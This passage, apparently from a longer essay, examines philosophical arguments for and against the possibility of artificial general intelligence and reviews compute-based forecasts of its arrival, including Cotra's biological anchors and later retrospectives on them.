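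According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the people who exist. After heads, you would be certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while after tails, you would have only a 1 per cent chance. If you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many people. Before you see your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at 50 per cent.

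The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports Chalmers's argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence makes easy evolution up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as extremely hard evolution. But anyone who accepts this assumption and thinks there is any chance at all that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does, and many people would rather give up the assumption than accept that.

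Without it, we need evidence that an intelligent species would not be certain to find. Any such species will find that its own ancestors evolved brains, but it might not find that other branches of the family tree did too. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

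So getting from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Such luck could still have been needed earlier, since nervous systems like these may have evolved only once. It could also have been needed later, since no other living species has human-level intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence, much as Deep Blue's methods led only to chess.

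They also draw evidence from timing, using an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly everyone will fail. The few who succeed will have spent roughly equal times on each of the three hard locks, and will have about as much time left at the end. A lot of unused time therefore suggests that there were few hard locks.

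The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have been habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required n very improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by a given time would be proportional to that time raised to the power n. So among planets that succeed before their time runs out, the share that succeed as early as we did is

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

That is about half for three steps, a fifth for seven, and one in three billion for a hundred. We can therefore be fairly sure that evolution did not need dozens of very improbable steps in a row. But the model limits only the number of such steps. Any single step could have been arbitrarily unlikely, just as a lock that takes a million years to open on average would look no different if we saw only the successes.

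Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. Chalmers would still need to show that a task easy enough for evolution will also be easy enough for engineers. Evolution searched across an entire planet for hundreds of millions of years, and repeating that search by brute force would take far more computing power than anyone has. Engineers may find shortcuts, but Shulman and Bostrom note that optimism about this needs evidence beyond the evolutionary argument.

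### Building without a theory

Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, and engineers have often built things before they fully understood how they worked. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without an adequate theory of why a curved wing produces lift. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how such engines turn heat into work.

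Language models are a more direct example. Their developers trained them to predict text, and the models became able to translate, write programs and explain jokes. The developers still can't say in much detail how the models do these things. People may disagree about whether doing them shows intelligence, but each used to require a person. So people can build a machine to do a mental task without first understanding how people do it.

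Hans Moravec argued that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and that animals and people likewise show that intelligence is possible. But birds did not show that a machine big enough to carry a person could fly. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. He thought that carrying even one man would require some new metal or new force. Newcomb was right about the geometry but underestimated what engineers could do with light engines and wood, and the Wrights flew two years later.

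The comparison with flight also exaggerates the Wrights' ignorance. About a century earlier, George Cayley had worked out that a flying machine needs enough lift to support its weight and enough thrust to overcome drag. The Wrights could measure both forces. In 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings, so they knew which shapes worked even though they couldn't fully explain why. AI researchers can measure how well a model does on a benchmark, but they have no measurement that relates to general intelligence as lift does to flight. They may still achieve general intelligence by improving many separate abilities, but they have much less reason than the Wrights had to think each improvement brings them closer.

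Steam engines and aeroplanes were invented without an adequate theory, but they are famous because they worked. The alchemists also lacked an adequate theory, and their centuries of trial and error never produced gold. Successful inventions can show that ignorance is not always an obstacle, but not that AGI will succeed too.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against machine intelligence is based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, provided the rules are precise enough for a computer to follow. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "These rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

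In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines. In his view, a computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so there is a sentence that it can't prove but that a mathematician who understands Gödel's theorem can see is true. The same reasoning applies to every computer, so the mathematician is not equivalent to any of them. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a more elaborate version. He concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate, and suggested that they involve quantum effects.

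Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply in 1960. The mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if the rules are consistent*, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the computer, she would have to know that its rules are consistent, and she probably couldn't know this about a program complicated enough to rival a human mathematician. Even experts are sometimes wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege had spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

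If people's reasoning is sometimes inconsistent, Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that reasons as they do. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) credits Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman, among others, with the concern that Gödel-based claims about the mind assume people are infallible.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote a version of Gödel's sentence that applies to people: "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas lacked general intelligence or that the rest of us had a power he didn't have.

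Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for AGI would be small. A machine could run a school or diagnose diseases without proving its own Gödel sentence, and very few people have ever needed to prove one. Chalmers replies to Penrose that even if the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can simulate, those processes are still physical, so engineers could try to build an artificial system that uses them too.

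### Skill, bodies and culture

Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out part of the answer. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, that much of human intelligence consists of skills for coping with everyday life, which people acquire by having bodies and living among other people. The AI programs of the time worked from facts and rules that programmers had written down. Dreyfus predicted that this approach would fail, because nobody could write down everything an adult knows about how to behave at a dinner party, for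 example.

Dreyfus was largely right about those programs, and he showed that general intelligence was probably unreachable by the methods of 1972. Later researchers found another method. A neural network learns to recognise a cat or continue a conversation from examples rather than from a list of rules, and what it learns may be as hard to put into words as a cyclist's balance. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed the brain might be a non-symbolic mechanical system, in which case engineers could try to build one.

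Dreyfus did not think neural networks solved the problem. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would generalise from its examples as we do only if it was like us in many other ways. In 2020 the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland took this argument further and concluded that AGI is impossible in principle. He wrote that computers do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world, and that without these they can't acquire intelligence like ours.

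This may be true of intelligence like ours, but AGI need not resemble it that closely. Language models have learned a great deal about dinner parties from text, without having had a childhood. They may lack other knowledge that people get only by doing things, which would limit them seriously in plumbing but less in accounting. If a machine did need a body and an upbringing, someone could try to provide them. In 1950 Turing considered building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and robots can already learn from their own movements. Fjelland's reasons therefore count against certain ways of building AGI, but they do not show that it is impossible in principle.

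Both philosophers also need to know that human intelligence requires a body and a culture, not merely that people happen to acquire it through them. If we lack an adequate account of intelligence, as step 1 says, it is hard to see how they could be certain of this.

### The lack of models

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a more ambitious argument. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), say that no one will ever engineer a machine with even the general cognitive ability of a crow. A simplified version runs as follows:

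1. An AGI must be at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to achieve this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They use "complex" to describe a system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose behaviour depends on its context and history, and whose range of possible states keeps changing. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine, and say it is mathematically impossible, like writing a program that can tell whether any other program will stop.

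*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) bases its argument mainly on a property called non-ergodicity. The essay illustrates this with a gamble in which a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large group of players will on average gain 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds should be about £13,000, with nearly all the money held by a few very lucky players. A player with fifty wins and fifty losses will have 52p.

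The average across many players is a poor guide to what will happen to one of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way. A machine-learning system is reliable only if the situations it meets come from the same distribution as its training examples. Because people keep creating new situations, they say, no sample of past behaviour can be adequate, and a system that does well in training may still do badly later.

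Their example also shows that non-ergodicity alone does not make something impossible to model. We have just modelled the gamble in a paragraph, and can predict very reliably what will happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then the obstacle must be some other feature of those systems. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a model will fail, just as a driver who learned in Ohio may well cope in Naples without any guarantee that she will.

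Replying to Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of the claim that we "cannot" model complex systems mathematically. It might mean that we know of no method for doing so, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the second meaning. Turing proved an impossibility of that kind when he showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith argue that each existing method falls short, then cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as concluding that the necessary advance in mathematics will never come. The opinion of two great physicists is some evidence, but physicists before Newton could not have foreseen calculus.

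Rapaport also doubts that an AGI needs such a good model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers have no such proof. People deal with complex systems all day, including one another, using incomplete and partly mistaken ideas of how they work. Rapaport suggests that an AGI could do the same.

Their premise about prediction is doubtful for a similar reason. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next month, but it can produce realistic storms. Likewise, an emulated brain would only have to behave like a reasonably capable person, not predict what any actual person will say next.

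The essay answers two common defences of AGI well. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this doesn't mean training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. The other defence relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They point out that this is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to simulating a particular brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

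In answering Deutsch's principle, though, Landgrebe and Smith accept that a complex system might be computable if someone had the right model of it. They write that "in-principle simulability is compatible with" their view that nobody can obtain the models in practice. That claim about feasibility is weaker than the mathematical impossibility they announce. They also accept that the brain is entirely physical and responds well to new situations. Every child grows such a brain without anyone having a mathematical model of it. They need to show that engineers can't produce a comparable system without a model either, and the success of trained networks makes that harder to believe.

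Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail whenever they meet a sequence of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Almost any long message typed to a chatbot is a new sequence of words, and Astra solved most of the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 under both test conditions. Landgrebe and Smith may mean situations that differ more deeply from the training data, but then they would need to say how deeply before anyone could test the claim.

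### A proof about learning

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published what looks more like the proof Rapaport asked for. They claim to have proved that nobody could produce human-like intelligence by machine learning in any realistic amount of time, even with perfect data. They do not say that AGI is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thought may be a form of computation.

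*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), in which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes their proof, sets out the problem. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the behaviour that people showed in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a certain length, that does slightly better than chance in new situations:

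Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours appropriate in s. If 20 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, a program that picked at random would be right 2 per cent of the time. The engineer's program has to beat that by a small margin, ε, which can shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too quickly. This goal seems very modest, so it would be striking if even this were unachievable.

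The proof connects this goal to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone is given a stream of questions with answers. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and she has to determine which. If she had a fast way to learn human-like behaviour from examples, she could give it the questions and answers as if they were situations and behaviour, then check whether the resulting program did better than chance on new questions. Since no fast method can solve this problem in general, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no fast way to learn human-like behaviour.

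Guerzhoy objects that their proof allows the examples to come from any distribution, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a well-made secret code. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every possible source of examples, but an engineer only needs a method that works for human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Similar situations usually call for similar responses, and most people asked "How are you?" give one of a few replies.

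Worst-case limits on learning do not settle whether general AI is possible. No fast method can learn every possible way of assigning labels to images, but programs have read handwritten postcodes for decades, because real handwriting is not an arbitrary pattern.

According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the patterns that particular learning systems learn easily. One could then try to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. But this would require knowing a good deal about how human behaviour is organised, which is part of the knowledge we lack, according to step 1. Guerzhoy's objection leaves open whether human-like behaviour is easy to learn.

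### What ignorance can support

Not knowing how to do something is no guide to whether it can be done. In 1800 nobody knew how to build an aeroplane, or how to use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, though people had been trying to do both for centuries. An observer could have said in either case that so many failures showed it was impossible, or that it was only a matter of time. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared with a ruler and compass, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in 1903.

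If we don't know what produces human intelligence, we can't infer from that alone that a machine must lack it or that we are about to build AGI by accident.

Chalmers has a stronger argument that general AI is possible in principle. There is good evidence that brains are physical and evolved without miracles, and neither claim requires an account of how people think. Unless that evidence is wrong, some physical systems have general intelligence, and anyone who says no artificial system could have it must identify something in a brain that no builder could reproduce. Lucas, Fjelland, and Landgrebe and Smith have not done so. Penrose has proposed a candidate, but if he is right, builders could try to use it too.

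The case that AGI is feasible is much weaker, because evolution may have been lucky, emulating a brain may take longer than Chalmers hopes, and many inventors who worked without a theory failed. The arguments that it is infeasible are no stronger. Gödel's theorem and the theorem about learning are sound mathematics whatever psychologists discover, but they imply nothing about AGI without a further claim about people that nobody has established.

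## Forecasts based on the brain and on evolution

Forecasters can estimate how much computing a brain does without knowing how it thinks. Some estimate how many operations (simple steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) a brain performs each second, or how many went into its learning or its evolution, and then work out when machines will be able to perform as many. They express their ignorance about natural intelligence as uncertainty about the number of operations.

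### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec started with the retina, at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, explains that about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce each report, so matching the retina takes

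1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that this gave 10¹³, a tenth as much. Nobody knew enough about the brain to say which method was better.

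Moravec predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the hardware to match the human brain in the 2020s, and he was right. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card with a list price of $2,000 that can perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Installing the card does not give a computer human intelligence, but Moravec had allowed for some delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with this much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

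### Counting synapses

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed in 2023. That year, graphics cards at about that price were still hundreds of times slower at standard precision.

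The answer also depends on how much of the brain's activity a model must simulate. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. A model that tracked only the firing of neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, one that also tracked the electrical currents inside each neuron would need 10²², and one that tracked single molecules would need 10⁴³. By extending the trend in hardware, they calculated that a million-dollar computer could run the first model in 2019 and the last in 2111. On that trend, needing 10²⁵ times more computing power delays the date by only 92 years.

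A machine might perform as well as a brain without copying it. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power this would require. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 10¹³ operations a second, and multiplying the highest gives about 10¹⁷.

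The range for operations per signal spans a factor of 100 because nobody knows how much of a synapse's activity matters to thinking. Carlsmith also calculated a limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published his work, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, though he adds that someone would still have to write the right software.

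### From running a brain to training one

A newborn baby has a brain but can't yet do a job. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the computing needed to train a machine rather than to run one. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not the same as AGI, though a machine that could do most of what people can do would probably count as transformative.

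Her lowest starting point is the computing a brain does while a person grows up and reaches peak productivity, which she puts at about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Machines learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Cotra therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, because if those amounts were enough, one of the companies would probably have built such a machine. This raised her median to 10²⁸.

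Her highest starting point is all the computing in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Most of it took place in tiny creatures such as nematode worms. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that this continued for 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Between these extremes, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network somewhat larger than a brain. She multiplied the number of operations a second by the seconds in each training example and the number of examples. The length of an example depends on how soon the network can get feedback on its performance. Feedback on a guess about the next word is almost immediate, but a plan for a business may take years to succeed or fail. Her middle case is roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, nine hours per example and 10¹⁴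 examples, or about 3 × 10³⁴ operations in all.

Another estimate assumes that a machine could have as few adjustable numbers as there are bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Cotra gave each estimate a probability of being roughly right:

| Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
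| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback in months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

All these figures are for the training methods of 2020. Better methods would need fewer operations.

### Turning ignorance into years

Suppose the computing available to train a machine grows fivefold a year. Each order of magnitude then takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ 5 years, or about 1.43. The time needed to get from the bottom of each range to the top is:

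- Carlsmith's range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷: 4 × 1.43 = about 6 years
- Cotra's unadjusted figures, from 10²⁴ for a lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution: 17 × 1.43 = about 24 years

The evolutionary figure is a hundred thousand trillion times the lifetime figure. But if the truth lay between them, a forecaster with no idea where would be uncertain by only 24 years, because exponential growth turns a large uncertainty about the brain into a moderate spread of dates.

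This works only if growth stays fast. If computing doubled every two and a half years instead, the same 17 orders of magnitude would take about 140 years. Fivefold growth in hardware also could not last long enough to reach the evolutionary figure without enormous improvements in efficiency. A chip from the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would use more than a hundred million times the energy the world uses in a year. More efficient chips, or training methods that need fewer operations, would have to close much of the gap.

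The calculation also assumes that some amount of computing in the range is enough. Cotra allowed for the possibility that it isn't by giving 10 per cent to "more than any of these". Her overall forecast, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors*, was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. She assumed that if none of the estimates was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. If she had given that possibility 50 per cent and kept the other probabilities in proportion, the chance by 2100 would have been about 44 per cent, and the median date would have moved into the next century or there would have been none.

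Cotra thought one could defend 25 per cent but did not see how anyone could defend 50. She pointed out that machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computing than evolution needed to produce those abilities. This is good evidence that engineers can sometimes do much better than evolution, but the doubt is about the abilities that machines still lacked.

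### Whether computing is the right thing to count

Yudkowsky thinks that no version of this method can work. He points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts of power, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts of computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either would use it.

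According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building intelligent machines, and how much computing they need given what they know. Forecasters can chart the first, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the other two. His example is a competition that Netflix ran to predict which films its customers would like. The winning entry in 2007 combined 107 models. A modern engineer might use the same computing to train one large model, but nobody then had a reliable way to get better results by doing that. Given what people knew in 2007, perhaps no realistic amount of computing would have been enough for AGI.

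Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI systems reliably improved as they used more power, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computing has this kind of relationship with ability.

Karnofsky is right that computing is a better measure than power, but machines improving with more computing does not show that anything special happens when they match the brain's amount. A commenter on his reply made a related objection, that evolution and human researchers search for solutions so differently that the resources one needs may be a poor guide to what the other needs. Another commenter replied that the two are connected, because researchers designed neural networks partly by studying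 brains. This connection makes the comparison somewhat more informative than the one with watts, but it is too loose to fix the number of operations within a factor of a thousand.

Karnofsky's better reply is that Cotra's estimates are useful as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. She did not assume that people would build it in the way she described, but by the time they could afford that method, they would probably have used it or found a cheaper one.

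Yudkowsky objects that the upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive method would work. In 2021 he suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Using evolution as a limit raises a similar problem, because Cotra's figure covers the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in, which someone would also have to simulate. And if human intelligence depended on a great deal of luck, running evolution again might not produce it.

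Another commenter suggested that suitable training data could run out before computing power did. Companies can gather huge amounts of text, but millions of examples of someone running a business for a year are harder to collect, and more computing power would not by itself supply them.

### What has happened since 2020

Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Newer models have probably used more.

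Grok 4's training therefore took about 500 times as many operations as Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. To compare it with her table, we also have to allow for better training methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵, or about 10²⁹, operations using 2020 methods. This is more than the table's 10²⁸ for a lifetime, and about a hundredth of the next estimate. The world economy had not been transformed by then, so Cotra was probably right to give the lifetime estimate only 5 per cent.

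The threefold rate comes from Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He reports that Cotra expected effective computing, which counts both extra hardware and better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. She was fairly accurate about spending and chip prices, but expected training methods to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year.

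Cotra had based that rate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a benchmark. Progress at the frontier of AI was much faster than on that older task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

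Her middle estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ operations is 11 orders of magnitude above what GPT-3 used. Growing by that much takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 11 years at 10.7-fold, so the mistake about growth changes the forecast date by nine years. Carlsmith's whole range for the brain, four orders of magnitude, changes it by only about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

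So the largest known error in Cotra's forecast was about how quickly researchers would improve their methods, not about brains. Alexander says that keeping only the middle estimate would hardly have changed the result. The error partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that forecasters could not predict the growth of knowledge. But he had also expected researchers to replace current methods with something too different to be treated as a steady gain in efficiency, and Alexander thinks this has not happened so far. The biggest change Alexander identifies came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computing on each answer.

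Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT-3 is harder to judge. Later language models have gone far beyond GPT-3, and at least one used more than a thousand times as much computing. But their developers also changed the training method, for example by rewarding correct answers to difficult problems, so nobody has tested exactly what he described.

The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. By 2022, Cotra had changed her median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI helps speed up AI research. Its median was 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

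Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already identified part of the problem in 2022. Cotra used a wide range of values for the computing required, but single values for some of the growth rates. Her forecast therefore included much uncertainty about brains and evolution but too little about the pace of research. She calculated less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as Crox's.

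Alexander considers it encouraging that correcting one or two numbers would have given Cotra a date near 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. Karnofsky had defended Moravec similarly, calling his forecast of human-level machines by 2010 to 2020 impressive because it was closer to Karnofsky's own expectation of about 2060 than the common view was, which was that no such machines were coming. Both men judged old forecasts by newer ones. Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence that a forecast is right, because current forecasters may share a mistake, such as assuming that more computing power will be enough.

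## Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation

More computing power will not be enough if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. John McCarthy thought it needed new ideas, and concluded that nobody could say when machines would reach human-level intelligence. A more general philosophical argument supports his view.

### Dating an idea that nobody has had

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued against people, many of them Marxists, who claimed to know the laws of history. What people know affects what they do, so predicting the course of history would require predicting the growth of knowledge. But we can't work out today what we will discover tomorrow, because then we would already have discovered it.

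Alasdair MacIntyre turned this into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. Syscoi's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021) recommends a lecture MacIntyre gave on why human affairs are unpredictable in 1972.

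The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, applied similar reasoning to AGI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduces in abridged form. Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, but says the field has made "no progress whatever" in six decades because researchers don't understand how people create new explanations. He thinks that until someone does, we can't even guess what an AGI program would have to do. He compares waiting for AGI to emerge from existing software to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

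Deutsch finds it plausible that we are a single idea away from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever, so he does not conclude that AGI is far away. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, lists the points that AGI is inevitable and that there is no sign it is imminent. These views are compatible, because there might be no sign of a new idea whether it was one year away or two hundred.

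Deutsch also argues that the idea can't be very difficult, because people have the ability and apes don't, so the information for it must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But those differences modify a brain that chimpanzees already have and that nobody knows how to build, so they could be a small part of what a programmer would need to supply. If Popper is right, it is also hard to see how Deutsch could know how difficult an idea is before anyone has had it.

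Deutsch's claim that there has been no progress towards AGI depends on his definition of it as a machine that creates explanations as a person does. The claim is hard to defend under the more common definition, because machines now do many cognitive tasks that they could not do in 2012.

Popper's argument is also limited to what people will discover, and a forecaster may only want to know when they will discover it. MacIntyre's prophet could have predicted that someone would find a better way to move heavy loads without inventing it himself. But he would have had little idea when, just as mathematicians waiting for a proof of Fermat's last theorem had little idea when it would come.

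The argument applies to AGI only if AGI needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. They also count Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as grind. It needed many small inventions that nobody could have described in advance, but so many engineers were working on the problem that their overall progress was predictable, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which. Progress is hard to predict when it depends on one particular idea that has no substitute.

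Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses a checkerboard puzzle to show how insights arrive. Thirty-two dominoes, each the size of two squares, can easily cover the board's 64 squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62? Someone could try arrangements for months without any sense of getting closer, then notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat thinks building general intelligence is a problem of this kind, and that we have no way to measure how close we are to solving it.

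Researchers disagree about whether he is right. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Of these, 52.4 per cent said that AGI still required a fundamental discovery, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. But 66 per cent said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of those who thought a discovery was necessary must have said this too. The sample is small, but Popper's argument is a problem for those 19, because they expect a fundamental discovery soon.

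### The record of past predictions

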